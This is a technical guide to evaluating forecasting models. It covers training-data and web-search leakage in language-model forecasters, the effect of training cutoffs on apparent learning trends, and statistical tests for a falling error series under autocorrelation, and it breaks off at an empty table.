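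Suppose the average squared error is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. Without leakage, the error before the cutoff might still be 0.15, in which case the whole gap comes from fresher knowledge. If it would be 0.20, the whole gap comes from leakage. In principle it could be anything up to 1, so leakage could be lowering the error by anything from 0 to 0.85. With more questions, we could estimate the 0.15 more precisely, but we still wouldn't know the error without leakage. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either. If the error before the cutoff would be 0.25 without leakage, and leakage lowers it by 0.05, the score is 0.20 on both sides.

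### A partial leak gives most of the gain

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie represent the leaky forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the true outcome:

P = (1 − w) × P_honest + w × Y.

*Y* is the outcome (1 or 0), and *w* is the share of the leaked signal that the model uses. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so the squared error is (1 − w)² times the honest squared error, *b₀*. The leak therefore reduces the squared error by

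b₀ − (1 − w)² b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w).

When w = 0.5, w(2 − w) is 0.75, so using half of the leaked signal gives 75% of the full inflation. Using 30% of it gives 51%. Suppose the forecast without the leak was 0.4 and the event happened, for a squared error of 0.36. A model that uses half of the leaked signal forecasts 0.7, and its squared error is 0.09.

The gain also depends on *b₀*. If the honest forecast was 0.9 and the event happened, the squared error was 0.01, so even perfect memory could reduce it by at most 0.01. Leakage therefore reduces error most on surprising outcomes, which also best distinguish a good forecaster.

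Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by planting a leak. They trained two copies of one model on the same text, including news-style documents about past questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. They varied the number of documents for each of 988 questions. The average Brier score improved by about 0.01 with a single document, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 for the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 for the hardest. The formula predicted most of this pattern but overestimated the gain for the hardest questions, where the model used less of the information in the documents.

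### Measuring the leak with an outside reference

Since the scores alone can't measure leakage, the evaluator needs other information about the honest error. One option is to look for a jump in error at a known cutoff, because memorised outcomes stop there while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. If the error is 0.16 just before the cutoff and 0.19 just after, the jump of 0.03 estimates the leakage at that point. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, requires an accurate cutoff date and enough questions near it, and it gives little information about leakage years earlier.

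In the planted experiment, the method found a jump of 0.052 at the right date for the copy that had read the outcomes, against 0.012 for the other copy. But the true gain averaged only 0.024 per planted question. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the first copy also learned to lean toward "no", which made it worse after the cutoff. The jump included that damage as well as the gain from memory.

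The other option is a difference-in-differences design, which compares the model with a clean control. The control's training text must not cover any of the outcomes, and its legitimate knowledge must fade in the same way as the tested model's. Suppose the tested model's error rises by 0.06 from the earlier questions to the later ones, and the control's rises by 0.04. Fading knowledge then accounts for 0.04 of the tested model's rise, and leakage for the other 0.02. The evaluator can add this 0.02 to the tested model's average error on the earlier questions to get an adjusted score.

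The two models don't need to be equally accurate, but a poorly matched control gives a misleading estimate of leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control, the leakage estimate for their main test model rose to 0.055, because this old and much weaker model could not show much benefit from recent knowledge. With a better-matched control, they found no significant leakage in any of five models that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison.

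A search for jumps in score found one in GPT-5.5, whose score dropped by 0.078 at its cutoff in December 2025, though only 60 of the questions came before that date. The same method found jumps at the right dates for two older models on programming problems already known to be in their training data. Tests on the other models found no significant jump, but this doesn't prove those models were free of leakage, because the tests could not reliably detect leakage below about 0.05.

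### Training on later data does not always help

A model trained on later data has an unfair advantage only if that data helps it predict the past. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026), using models that forecast stock-market returns from numbers instead of text. Other researchers had trained a version of each model for every year, using only data up to the end of that year. Chen and colleagues could therefore repeat a forecast with the same recent prices and change only the training cutoff.

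For forecasts starting in 2010, for example, the clean version is the one trained on data to the end of 2009. The test compares its squared error with the average for the versions trained to the end of 2010, 2011 and 2012. Among versions trained on US companies, the later ones were less accurate for the US market in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast length. Measured as a percentage of a simple benchmark's error, the error would fall by 0.72 points on average if the cutoff moved from 2008 to 2009, and rise by 5.65 points if it moved from 2009 to 2010.

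A change in a forecast helps only if it is in the right direction and not too large. If the clean forecast has error *E* (the outcome minus the forecast) and the later model changes the forecast by *D*, the squared error falls by

E² − (E − D)² = 2ED − D².

Suppose the company's clean forecast is 10 months and the project takes 12, so *E* is 2. Raising the forecast by 1 month reduces the squared error by 3, from 4 to 1. Lowering it by 1 month increases the squared error by 5, from 4 to 9. The later models' forecasts differed a lot from the clean model's, but usually didn't correct its errors enough. Patterns learned from later markets may have fitted earlier ones less well.

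Later training data did not always hurt. For versions trained on companies worldwide, the typical effect on the US forecasts was a small improvement of 1.37 points. Each yearly version was also trained separately, so some of the differences may come from the training process. By contrast, a text model that remembers an election result already has the answer. An evaluator should therefore report a training cutoff later than the forecast date as a violation, even when its effect on accuracy is unknown. Chen and colleagues also note that the model designs did not exist at most of the forecast dates, so even their clean forecasts contain some hindsight.

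### Searching a frozen copy of the web

A forecasting model often searches the web before it answers, which creates another leak even if its training cutoff is early enough. To prevent this, many evaluators limit the search to pages dated before the prediction date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on about 390 questions with known outcomes. Google returned at least one page with major information from after the prediction date for 71% of the questions, and a page that gave the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

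The later information leaked in several ways. A page about missile launches first appeared in 2017, but its owners updated it through 2023. An article from 2016 listed related stories, including one about a launch in 2023. Some pages gave the wrong date for their last update. Others revealed later information through what they left out, such as a history of US-Iran conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

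El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on 93 questions for which the search had returned the answer. The model's average Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. It scored 0.244 with no pages, so the clean pages barely helped. The gap between the leaked and clean scores probably overstates the effect in an ordinary test, because the researchers chose questions with leaked answers and removed the clean pages that would normally dilute the leak.

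Even the order of search results can reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022. The top results were about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became strongly associated with it only in 2023. Some date filters work better than others. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that the Brave search engine's filter was quite reliable, but still used a second filter on the content of each page. *FutureSim* (2026) found problems with date filters in search services, including Brave, and used its own collection of 7.36 million news articles instead.

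The safest approach is to search a *frozen corpus*, a stored copy of pages as they were before the prediction date. FutureSearch collects 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question at the time of the prediction, and its models can later search only those pages. Its current benchmark has 1,907 questions, according to its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). The company can therefore test a change to its system within hours, but it still treats live tournaments as the final test because a team can overfit a benchmark it uses repeatedly.

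In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a model that searched frozen copies of pages did as well as the market price on 150 resolved prediction-market questions. With only a filter on publication dates, it appeared to beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score. The frozen copies did not remove every leak, because the search still slightly favoured research papers and software that became prominent later. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) avoids this problem by ranking pages using only its archive of about 20 million news pages saved before the prediction date.

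### How a training cutoff can reverse a learning trend

If a model's fixed training cutoff falls in the middle of the record, the model may have memorized outcomes from before the cutoff, which makes its early errors too small. After the cutoff, its general knowledge becomes more out of date with every case, which makes its later errors larger. Both effects make it harder to see a fall in error as the record grows.

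Suppose an evaluator replays six years of open-source projects with a language model whose training text ends in December 2023, giving it a growing list of finished projects at each prediction date. Suppose also that the list reduces the model's average error by 0.2 months each year. Until the cutoff, outcomes the model remembers from its training text lower the error by 0.8 months. After the cutoff, its outdated knowledge raises the error by 0.2 months each year.

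| Year | Error without either effect | Effect of the cutoff | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.0 months | −0.8 | 3.2 months |
| 2022 | 3.8 | −0.8 | 3.0 |
| 2023 | 3.6 | −0.8 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 3.4 | +0.2 | 3.6 |
| 2025 | 3.2 | +0.4 | 3.6 |
| 2026 | 3.0 | +0.6 | 3.6 |

The average measured error rises from 3.0 months before the cutoff to 3.6 after it, so the model appears to get worse as its record grows. Using only the later cases removes the leak but does not reveal the improvement, because the error stays at 3.6. In other data the leak could exaggerate the improvement instead, since Chen and colleagues found that training on later data often made forecasts of the past less accurate.

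Date-filtered searches can distort the trend in the same way. In the study by El Lahib and colleagues, 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. Older pages have had more time to pick up later news, so the leaks help the model most on the earliest cases.

To isolate the effect of the growing record, the evaluator can run the same language model twice on each case, once with all the finished projects and once with only the first 30. Both runs have the same training cutoff, so if the full record's advantage in accuracy grows over time, that suggests the extra cases help. The comparison works best on cases after the cutoff, because more examples help little when the model has already memorized the outcome.

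The evaluator could instead use a different model version for each year, each trained only on text from before that year. This avoids leaked outcomes and keeps the model's general knowledge equally up to date each year. But the newer versions may be better models, so the error could fall from year to year even if the growing record did not help.

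## Building the error series and fitting its slope

A replay produces a list of stored predictions, each with its date and the size of its training set. To test whether the model improves, the evaluator calculates the error of each prediction, averages the errors by period and fits a line to the averages.

Each error is dated by its prediction, even if the outcome came much later. Project D started in September 2021 and finished in June 2022, so its error counts toward September 2021, when the model predicted its outcome from the few cases it had. Sorting by finish date would mix slow projects predicted by an early model with quick ones predicted by a later model.

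Suppose the company has replayed six years of projects, and the average errors in the 12 half-years were 31%, 30%, 27%, 22%, 20%, 24%, 27%, 27%, 23%, 19%, 17% and 21%. The error seems to fall, with a rise in the middle.

### Choosing how to measure the error

These figures are *mean absolute percentage errors* (MAPE). The evaluator divides each project's absolute error by its true duration, then averages the results. A prediction of 10 months for a project that takes 8 is 25% off.

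Percentages make small and large projects comparable, but they treat high and low predictions differently. If the model predicts 10 months and the project takes 5, the error is 100%. If it predicts 5 and the project takes 10, the error is only 50%. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that a forecast of zero never has an error above 100%, so it can score better than a serious forecast that is sometimes far too high. *What is the Connection Between Issues, Bugs, and Enhancements?* (2017), a study of more than 800 software projects, used the mean absolute error instead because percentage errors become huge when the true value is close to zero. Percentages can also mislead a test for improvement. A two-month miss is 40% of a five-month project but 20% of a ten-month one, so if projects get longer, the MAPE can fall while the model misses by as many months as before.

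The average squared error is lowest when the model predicts the mean, and the average absolute error is lowest when it predicts the median. Suppose five similar projects take 4, 5, 6, 7 and 28 months, so their mean is 10 and their median is 6. Predicting 10 for all five gives an average squared error of 82 and an average absolute error of 7.2 months. Predicting 6 raises the squared error to 98 and lowers the absolute error to 5.2 months. The two measures can also show different trends, as in the earlier example of a company with 4-month and 20-month projects, where the squared error fell and the absolute error stayed at 8 months. The evaluator should normally score the model with the kind of error it was fitted to minimise, unless another kind matches the company's costs better.

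### Averaging by period

Single errors vary too much to show a trend, so the evaluator averages them over periods that do not overlap. A period can be a fixed stretch of time or a fixed number of cases. *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error* (2018), for example, plots the average error of every 50 successive predictions. Shorter periods give more points, but each point is noisier. If a model gets 20% of yes-or-no predictions wrong, its measured error rate over 20 cases will typically be off by about 9 percentage points.

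Data-stream researchers often plot a running average instead. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, define it after *i* predictions as

P(i) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eᵢ) / i,

where *e₁* is the first error. Poor early predictions keep this average high. In the company's series, it ends at 24%, although the last three half-years averaged 19%. A running average is also unsuitable for fitting a slope. Each value contains all the errors in the value before it, so the curve is smooth even when the errors are not, and the trend looks much more certain than it is.

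Finlay, Pears and Connor's 2014 study of software builds, *Data stream mining for predicting software build outcomes using source code metrics*, shows the danger. They went through 198 attempts to build an IBM program, in date order, and predicted which would succeed. They used the first 20 builds to start the model and divided the rest into four unequal phases. Average accuracy rose from 52% in the first phase to 55%, 65% and 72% in the next three, and they reported a p value of 0.0 for the differences.

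That test treated the accuracy figures within each phase as separate observations. But a single prediction is either right or wrong, so at 52% accuracy the standard deviation should be about 0.5. The reported figure was 0.025, and in the last phase it was zero. The numbers therefore look like a running accuracy, in which neighbouring values are nearly the same. The rise is also weak evidence of learning from the inputs, because until the method had seen 160 builds, it built no decision tree and predicted whichever outcome had been more common. Finlay and colleagues also describe updating the model with each build before classifying that build, which is leakage.

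### Leaving out periods that have not matured

The end of the series needs care because some of the newest projects are still running. Suppose the model misses by 12% on quick projects and 30% on slow ones, and the company starts equal numbers of each. The true average for a 13th half-year would be 21%, but if only the quick projects have finished, the evaluator gets 12%. Adding 12% to the series gives a fitted line that falls by 1.09 percentage points per half-year, compared with 0.80 using the true average.

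Epidemiologists call this problem *truncation*. In *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients*, Vekaria, Overton and colleagues (2021) note that late in an outbreak, truncation may have a negligible effect on the average length of hospital stays. They add that it can still matter when time is one of the predictors, because it removes few early cases but many recent ones. A test for improvement uses time as a predictor. The effect can be large. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, correcting for truncation raised the estimated average incubation period of COVID-19 from 3.49 to 4.69 days.

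The simplest remedy in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, a guide to tracking epidemics, is to drop the last few dates or mark them as unreliable. For the company, this means leaving out all of a half-year's projects, even those already finished, until every one has matured. With a maturity lag of 18 months and a record that ends in December 2026, the last half-year in the series is the first half of 2025. Including a half-year too early can make the model's error look too high as well as too low. Percentage errors are often largest on short projects, so scoring only those could make a recent half-year look worse than it was.

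Prati and de Faria offer an alternative for models that predict classes. Until a case's label arrives, they count the case using the model's own probabilities, adjusted to match how often past predictions were right. This makes monitoring a live model more up to date, but they found that it only partly corrects the bias when the delay depends on the outcome. It is also a poor basis for testing whether a model improves, because the newest points would mostly be the model's own estimate of its accuracy.

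Yes-or-no questions with distant deadlines need a stricter rule, which is to use only those for which either answer could have been confirmed by the evaluation date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. By 2025 the answer "no" was known, but "yes" could not have been confirmed before 2026. A test set of already resolved questions therefore includes such a question only if the answer is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and 10% in another had resolved early in this way.

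### Time, case number or training cases

The evaluator can plot the same errors against calendar time, the case's position in the record, or *n*, the number of admissible training cases on the prediction date. Calendar time shows what the company experienced, but *n* is the quantity that should matter if the model is learning from its record.

The three can differ a lot. Suppose the company started 20 projects in 2022 and 60 in 2023, and waits a year for each outcome. During 2023 the case number rises by 60, but *n* rises by only 20, because only the 2022 projects mature that year. The model can't learn from the 60 projects started in 2023 until they mature in 2024, so they can't be the reason if the error falls in 2023.

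The axis also determines the shape of the curve. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) warns that calling a curve "exponential" or a "power law" has no clear meaning until the horizontal axis is specified. For example, if the error is proportional to 1/√n and the record doubles every year, the curve is a power law in *n* but an exponential in time, with the error falling by 29% each year.

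### The usual shape of a learning curve

A *learning curve* shows a model's error against the number of cases it has trained on. The usual formula is

error = a + b·n^(−c).

Here *a* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, *b* sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and *c* sets how quickly that removable error shrinks. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) gives 1/2 and 1 as the typical values of *c* for models with a fixed number of parameters. With *a* = 15, *b* = 50 and *c* = 1/2, the error is 30.8% at 10 cases, 22.9% at 40 and 19.0% at 160, because the removable part halves each time the record grows fourfold.

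One explanation for the shape is that a model masters common situations before rare ones. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* describes a learner that meets *K* kinds of situation. If all kinds are equally common, the share it has not mastered after *D* cases is e^(−D/K), so with 20 kinds of project it would be 37% after 20 cases and 5% after 60. If a few kinds are common and many are rare, the share follows a power law, which falls much more slowly at large *D*.

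A straight line in time fits such a curve badly. Suppose the company's error follows the formula above exactly, and *n* grows by 10 every half-year, from 10 to 120. A line fitted to the first six half-years falls by 1.7 points per half-year, and one fitted to the last six falls by 0.3. Both lines come from the same curve, but someone comparing them might conclude that something had made the model almost stop learning. A test that covers only the later years could easily miss the improvement.

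Plotting the error against log *n* helps because each doubling of the record gets the same width. In the example, the error falls by 4.6 points as the record grows from 10 to 20 cases, by 3.3 from 20 to 40 and by 2.3 from 40 to 80. The curve still bends, but much less than when plotted against time. When *c* is small, n^(−c) is roughly 1 − c·ln *n* and the line is nearly straight. Log *n* is therefore the better choice when the record has grown several times over. The two axes give almost the same picture if the record has grown by only a fifth, and they are equivalent if it doubles at regular intervals, because log *n* then rises steadily with time.

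If you take the logarithm of the error as well, the relation is a straight line only when the remaining error *a* is zero, according to *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020). That is unlikely for project durations.

No formula suits every model. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, report that studies often find that the power law fits well when *a* is included. But in one study of 121 data sets, an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and the power law in 13. Viering and Loog also doubt that a straight line in log *n* can hold indefinitely, because it would eventually put the error below zero.

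Some curves do not fall steadily. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested learning methods on 265 data sets and found that about 14% of the curves either rose significantly somewhere or failed to flatten out smoothly. The share was 1.5% for decision trees, 3.8% for nearest neighbours (which resembles estimation by analogy) and 45.7% for quadratic discriminant analysis. A flat or rising stretch in a replay may therefore come from the method.

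The learning curves in these studies average results over many training sets of each size. A replay has only one training set for each date and tests the resulting model on whichever cases came next, so its error series will be much rougher than these curves.

### The least-squares slope

The least-squares line is the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Let *k* be the number of periods, *x* the position of each on the horizontal axis, *y* its average error, and x̄ and ȳ the means of *x* and *y*. The slope is

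slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)².

A *residual*, *r*, is the distance from a point to the line, positive if the point lies above it. The ordinary standard error of the slope is

SE = √[ (Σr² / (k − 2)) / Σ(x − x̄)² ].

For the company, *x* runs from 1 to 12, x̄ is 6.5 and ȳ is 24.

| Half-year (x) | Error (y) | (x − 6.5)(y − 24) | Error on the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −38.5 | 28.9 | 2.1 |
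| 2 | 30 | −27.0 | 28.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 27 | −10.5 | 27.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 22 | 5.0 | 26.2 | −4.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 6.0 | 25.3 | −5.3 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.0 | 24.4 | −0.4 |
| 7 | 27 | 1.5 | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 27 | 4.5 | 22.7 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 23 | −2.5 | 21.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 19 | −17.5 | 20.9 | −1.9 |
| 11 | 17 | −31.5 | 20.0 | −3.0 |
| 12 | 21 | −16.5 | 19.1 | 1.9 |

The third column adds up to −127, and Σ(x − x̄)² is 143, so the slope is −127/143 = −0.89. On average, the error fell by 0.89 percentage points per half-year, or from 28.9% to 19.1% over the whole series.

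The squared residuals add up to 103.2. Dividing by k − 2 = 10 gives 10.32, and the standard error is √(10.32/143) = 0.27. This is roughly how far the fitted slope would typically be from the true slope if the company could repeat the same years with different random outcomes.

The *t value* is the slope divided by its standard error, −3.31 here (calculated from unrounded figures). The *p value* is the probability of a t value at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true slope were zero. With 10 degrees of freedom (the 12 periods minus the two numbers that define the line), it is about 0.008, or 1 in 125, so a flat trend with random scatter would rarely produce such a slope. The p value is not the probability that the model failed to learn. It also does not identify why the error fell, which could be because the projects became easier.

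This calculation also assumes that the residuals are independent and roughly normally distributed, with the same spread throughout. Viering and Loog advise caution with p values from learning curves because errors usually can't be negative, which makes a normal distribution doubtful. Independence is a bigger concern because the residuals come in runs, with four negative followed by three positive. The standard error is therefore probably too small and needs a correction for autocorrelation.

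The same formulas work on other axes. If *n* was 10 in the first half-year and grew by 10 each half-year after that, the slope against log *n* is −3.0 points per doubling of the record. With *c* fixed at 1/2 or 1, fitting the line against n^(−c) estimates *a*, the error that would remain with unlimited data.

| Fit to the 12 half-years | Share of variation explained | Error with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
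| Straight line in time | 52% | no lower limit |
| Straight line in log n | 56% | no lower limit |
| a + b·n^(−1/2) | 54% | 16.7% |
| a + b·n^(−1) | 49% | 20.9% |

The four fits are almost equally good, so 12 points can't show which shape is right, or whether the company should expect its error to settle at about 17%, settle at about 21%, or keep falling. The evaluator should therefore choose the axis for its meaning instead of its fit, and shouldn't extend the line far beyond the data. The straight line in time, for example, would reach zero error after about 17 years.

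### Choices that change the slope

Several reasonable decisions about the same series lead to quite different results, and two mistakes make the trend look far more certain.

| Version of the series | Slope per half-year | t value | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 half-years, equal weights | −0.89 | −3.3 | 0.008 |
| First two half-years left out | −0.59 | −1.6 | 0.14 |
| Weighted by number of projects | −0.80 | −2.6 | 0.03 |
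| One very bad prediction in the last half-year | −0.50 | −1.3 | 0.22 |
| 13th half-year added with only quick projects (mistake) | −1.09 | −4.3 | 0.001 |
| Running average (mistake) | −0.60 | −7.8 | below 0.001 |

The early periods matter most, because the first models in a replay can make very large errors. For some methods, the error rises before it falls. Yan and colleagues cite a proof that this happens with one classical method, and that the error is highest when the number of training cases equals the number of inputs. A replay that starts near such a peak will show a real and steep fall in error, but this might only mean that a model fitted to ten cases is bad. Leaving out the early periods tests whether the model still improves once it has a reasonable amount of data, which is often more useful to know. It also removes the part of the curve where learning is fastest, so the result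 should be weaker.

An outlier changes the slope most when it falls near either end of the series. If a half-year's average rises by *d*, the slope changes by d(x − x̄)/Σ(x − x̄)². If the last half-year has ten projects and the model misses one of them by 120% instead of 20%, that half-year's average rises by 10 points and the slope changes from −0.89 to −0.50. The same miss in the sixth half-year would change the slope only to −0.92. Using squared errors makes the slope more sensitive to outliers.

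The evaluator can reduce the effect by using the median error of each period, by capping very large errors, or by using the Theil–Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. For the company, the Theil–Sen slope is −1.0, and the bad prediction changes it to −0.7. But rare large misses may cost the company the most money, so the evaluator needs to report when a result holds only after capping them.

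Unequal numbers of cases raise a similar problem. If the company predicted 2 projects in the first half-year, 4 in the second and so on up to 24 in the last, equal weights give each project in the first half-year 12 times as much influence on the slope as each project in the last. Weighting each period by its number of projects corrects this, and gives the same slope as a line fitted to the individual errors, dated by half-year. But it also gives the early periods little weight. Large periods may need less weight than this, because projects that start together often share the same conditions.

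An evaluator who tries all these versions and reports the one with the smallest p value will often find an improvement by luck. It is safest to choose the loss, the axis, the length of the periods, the first and last period, the weights and the treatment of outliers before calculating any errors. None of these choices requires seeing the results. The company's costs can determine the loss, the number of inputs can determine the smallest acceptable training set, and the maturity lag determines the last period. The evaluator should also decide in advance whether to test for a change in either direction or only for a fall, because testing only for a fall would halve the p value here to 0.004. The other versions are still worth reporting as checks, and in this example they would show that the evidence for improvement depends heavily on the first year.

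## Testing the slope when errors are correlated

The runs in the company's residuals suggest *autocorrelation*, a correlation between errors that are close together in time. Positive autocorrelation makes the ordinary test produce false positives too often, so the p value of 0.008 may be much too low.

### Why neighbouring errors are alike

A project that starts in December and one that starts in January belong to different half-years, but their outcome periods mostly overlap. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) gives the standard rule that even the best possible forecasts made *q* periods ahead can have errors that are correlated up to *q* − 1 periods apart. For projects that take up to 18 months, or three half-years, errors can be correlated up to two half-years apart.

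Successive models also share most of their training data. If the record grows by 10 cases every half-year, from 10 to 120, half of the second model's training cases were also used to train the first. By the last model, 92% of the cases were also used to train the model before it. If the early projects were unusually slow by chance, every later model will predict durations that are too long, with the bias fading only gradually.

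Finally, one shock can affect neighbouring cases together. For example, a slump in the clients' industry may delay every project in progress, including projects from several half-years.

### How often the ordinary test goes wrong

An autocorrelated series tends to stay high for a while and then low for a while. Over a short period, a single swing looks like a trend.

The Mann–Kendall test is a common test for trend that compares every pair of values. In *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, Romano and Tirlea (2024) measured how often it finds a false trend when successive values are correlated. They simulated series with no trend, in which each value was ρ times the previous one plus new random noise. A one-sided test at the 5% level should find a trend in 5% of them.

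| Autocorrelation (ρ) | 10 periods | 50 periods | 100 periods | 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.6 | 18.3% | 20.0% | 19.6% | 20.6% |

A longer series doesn't help, because the test underestimates the random variation by about the same factor at every length. Negative autocorrelation has the opposite effect. At ρ = −0.6, the test found a trend in fewer than 1% of the series, so it would also miss many real trends.

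A single autocorrelated series can appear to have a convincing trend when it has none. Butler (2015), in *Mann-Kendall for autocorrelated data*, generated 100 values with an autocorrelation of 0.8 and no trend, and the Mann–Kendall test gave a p value of 0.00007.

### Correcting the standard error

The lag-1 autocorrelation of the residuals measures how closely each one resembles the next:

r₁ = Σ rₜrₜ₊₁ / Σ rₜ².

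For the company, this is 45.7/103.2 = 0.44. If the correlation fades in the same way as in the simulations (ρ at one period, ρ² at two and so on), the standard error of the slope needs to be larger by a factor of about

√[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.44 the factor is 1.61, which raises the standard error from 0.27 to 0.43. The t value falls from −3.31 to −2.05, and the p value rises from 0.008 to about 0.07. The twelve half-years hold as much information about the trend as 4.6 independent ones. The p value of 0.07 is based on 10 degrees of freedom. With 2.6, the effective sample size minus two, it would be about 0.15.

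The factor is exact only for long series. *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression* (Matalas and Sankarasubramanian, 2003) derives the factor for a series of any length. At ρ = 0.5, autocorrelation multiplies the variance of the slope by 1.20 with 5 periods, 2.53 with 25 and 2.88 with 100, approaching 3 as the series gets longer. For the company's 12 periods, the formula multiplies the standard error by 1.38 instead of 1.61, and the p value would be about 0.04.

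That smaller correction doesn't account for the fitted line following part of the slow swings, which makes the residuals less scattered than the true errors. At ρ = 0.44 and 12 periods, this makes the estimated variance about 22% too low. Allowing for this as well gives a factor of 1.56 and a p value of about 0.06, so the simple formula happens to be nearly right here.

The estimate of ρ is a bigger problem because fitting a line also removes some of the autocorrelation. With 12 independent errors, the estimate would average −0.17 instead of zero, so the company's true autocorrelation could easily be higher than 0.44. If it is 0.6, the same calculation gives a p value of about 0.12.

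The correction also depends on how the correlation fades as values get further apart in time. Matalas and Sankarasubramanian compared the pattern above with a "long memory" process, in which distant values stay weakly correlated. With a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5 and 1,000 periods, the variance of the slope rose by a factor of 20 under long memory and by 3 under the simpler pattern. With 25 periods, the factors were similar (2.3 and 2.5), so the difference between the patterns matters mainly for long series.

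### Newey–West can make the error smaller

The Newey–West method, the usual correction in econometrics, doesn't assume a particular pattern of correlation. It multiplies each residual by x − x̄, its period's distance from the middle of the series. It then adds up the squares of these values and the products of nearby pairs, giving less weight to pairs that are further apart. To get the standard error, it takes the square root of the total and then divides by Σ(x − x̄)².

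For the company, Newey–West with one lag lowers the standard error from an uncorrected 0.27 to 0.21 and the p value to 0.002, although the residuals are positively correlated. Adding a second lag lowers the standard error to 0.20.

This is partly due to chance, because the largest residuals fall in the fourth, fifth, seventh and eighth half-years, near the middle, where they have little influence on the slope. But the method also has a built-in bias in short series. Least squares makes the weighted residuals add up to exactly zero, so including every lag at full weight would give a standard error of zero.

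Casini (2021), in *Theory of Evolutionary Spectra for Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Inference*, notes that tests based on such standard errors reject too often when dependence is strong. "Fixed-b" versions, which use many more lags and stricter critical values, reduce this problem but assume the process does not change over time.

A simpler approach is to average over longer periods. The company's yearly averages are 30.5, 24.5, 22, 27, 21 and 19. The slope is −1.8 points per year, and the p value is 0.06 with no correction. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the residuals is now −0.32, so positive autocorrelation no longer seems to be a problem, though six points are too few to be sure. Collaud Coen, Andrews and colleagues (2020) warn in *Effects of the prewhitening method, the time granularity, and the time segmentation* that even yearly averages may remain autocorrelated, and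 that averaging leaves fewer points to test.

### The Mann–Kendall test

The Mann–Kendall test uses only the order of the values, so one very large error can't dominate it. For every pair of periods, the evaluator scores +1 if the later error is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they are equal. *S* is the sum of these scores. The company's 12 half-years form 66 pairs. The error falls in 50 of them, rises in 13 and stays the same in 3, so *S* = 13 − 50 = −37.

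If the values are independent and have no trend, *S* has a mean of zero and a variance of

V = [k(k − 1)(2k + 5) − Σ m(m − 1)(2m + 5)] / 18,

where the sum covers each group of *m* equal values. The company has one such group, the three half-years at 27%, so V = (3,828 − 66)/18 = 209. The test moves *S* one step toward zero, because *S* takes only whole values, and divides by the standard deviation:

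Z = (−37 + 1)/√209 = −2.49.

The p value is about 0.013. The usual measure of the trend's size is *Sen's slope*, another name for the Theil–Sen slope, which is −1.0 for the company.

Using ranks doesn't protect the test from autocorrelation. Hamed and Rao's correction multiplies the variance of *S* by

1 + 2/[k(k − 1)(k − 2)] × Σ (k − j)(k − j − 1)(k − j − 2) rⱼ,

where *rⱼ* is the autocorrelation at lag *j* of the ranks, and the sum includes only lags at which it is statistically significant. Before ranking, the evaluator removes the trend. Yue, Pilon and colleagues (2002), in *The influence of autocorrelation on the ability to detect trend*, tested this on simulated series without a trend. It reduced the number of false positives for the most part, but with 20 or 50 periods they were still far more common than 5%. In Butler's example, it raised the p value from 0.00007 to 0.03, which would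 still count as significant. It multiplied the variance by 3.5, although (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) is 9 when ρ is 0.8. Multiplying by 9 would have given a p value of nearly 0.2.

The alternative is *prewhitening*, which removes the autocorrelation before the test by subtracting r₁ times the previous value from each value. In simulations without a trend, Yue and colleagues found that this brought false positives back to about 5%. But prewhitening also removes part of any real trend. If the error falls by *b* each period, the prewhitened series falls by only (1 − r₁)b. A trend also raises the estimate of r₁, because early values are high and late ones low. The company's r₁ is 0.60 before removing the trend and about 0.45 after, so prewhitening the original series leaves only 40% of the slope.

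Yue and colleagues therefore proposed trend-free prewhitening:

1. Estimate Sen's slope and subtract the trend.
2. Estimate r₁ from what remains, and prewhiten it.
3. Add the trend back.
4. Apply the Mann–Kendall test.

This finds more of the real trends, but Collaud Coen and colleagues point out that it also produces more false ones. They recommend running the test after both kinds of prewhitening and accepting a trend only if both results are significant.

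| Version of the test | S | Variance | Z | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
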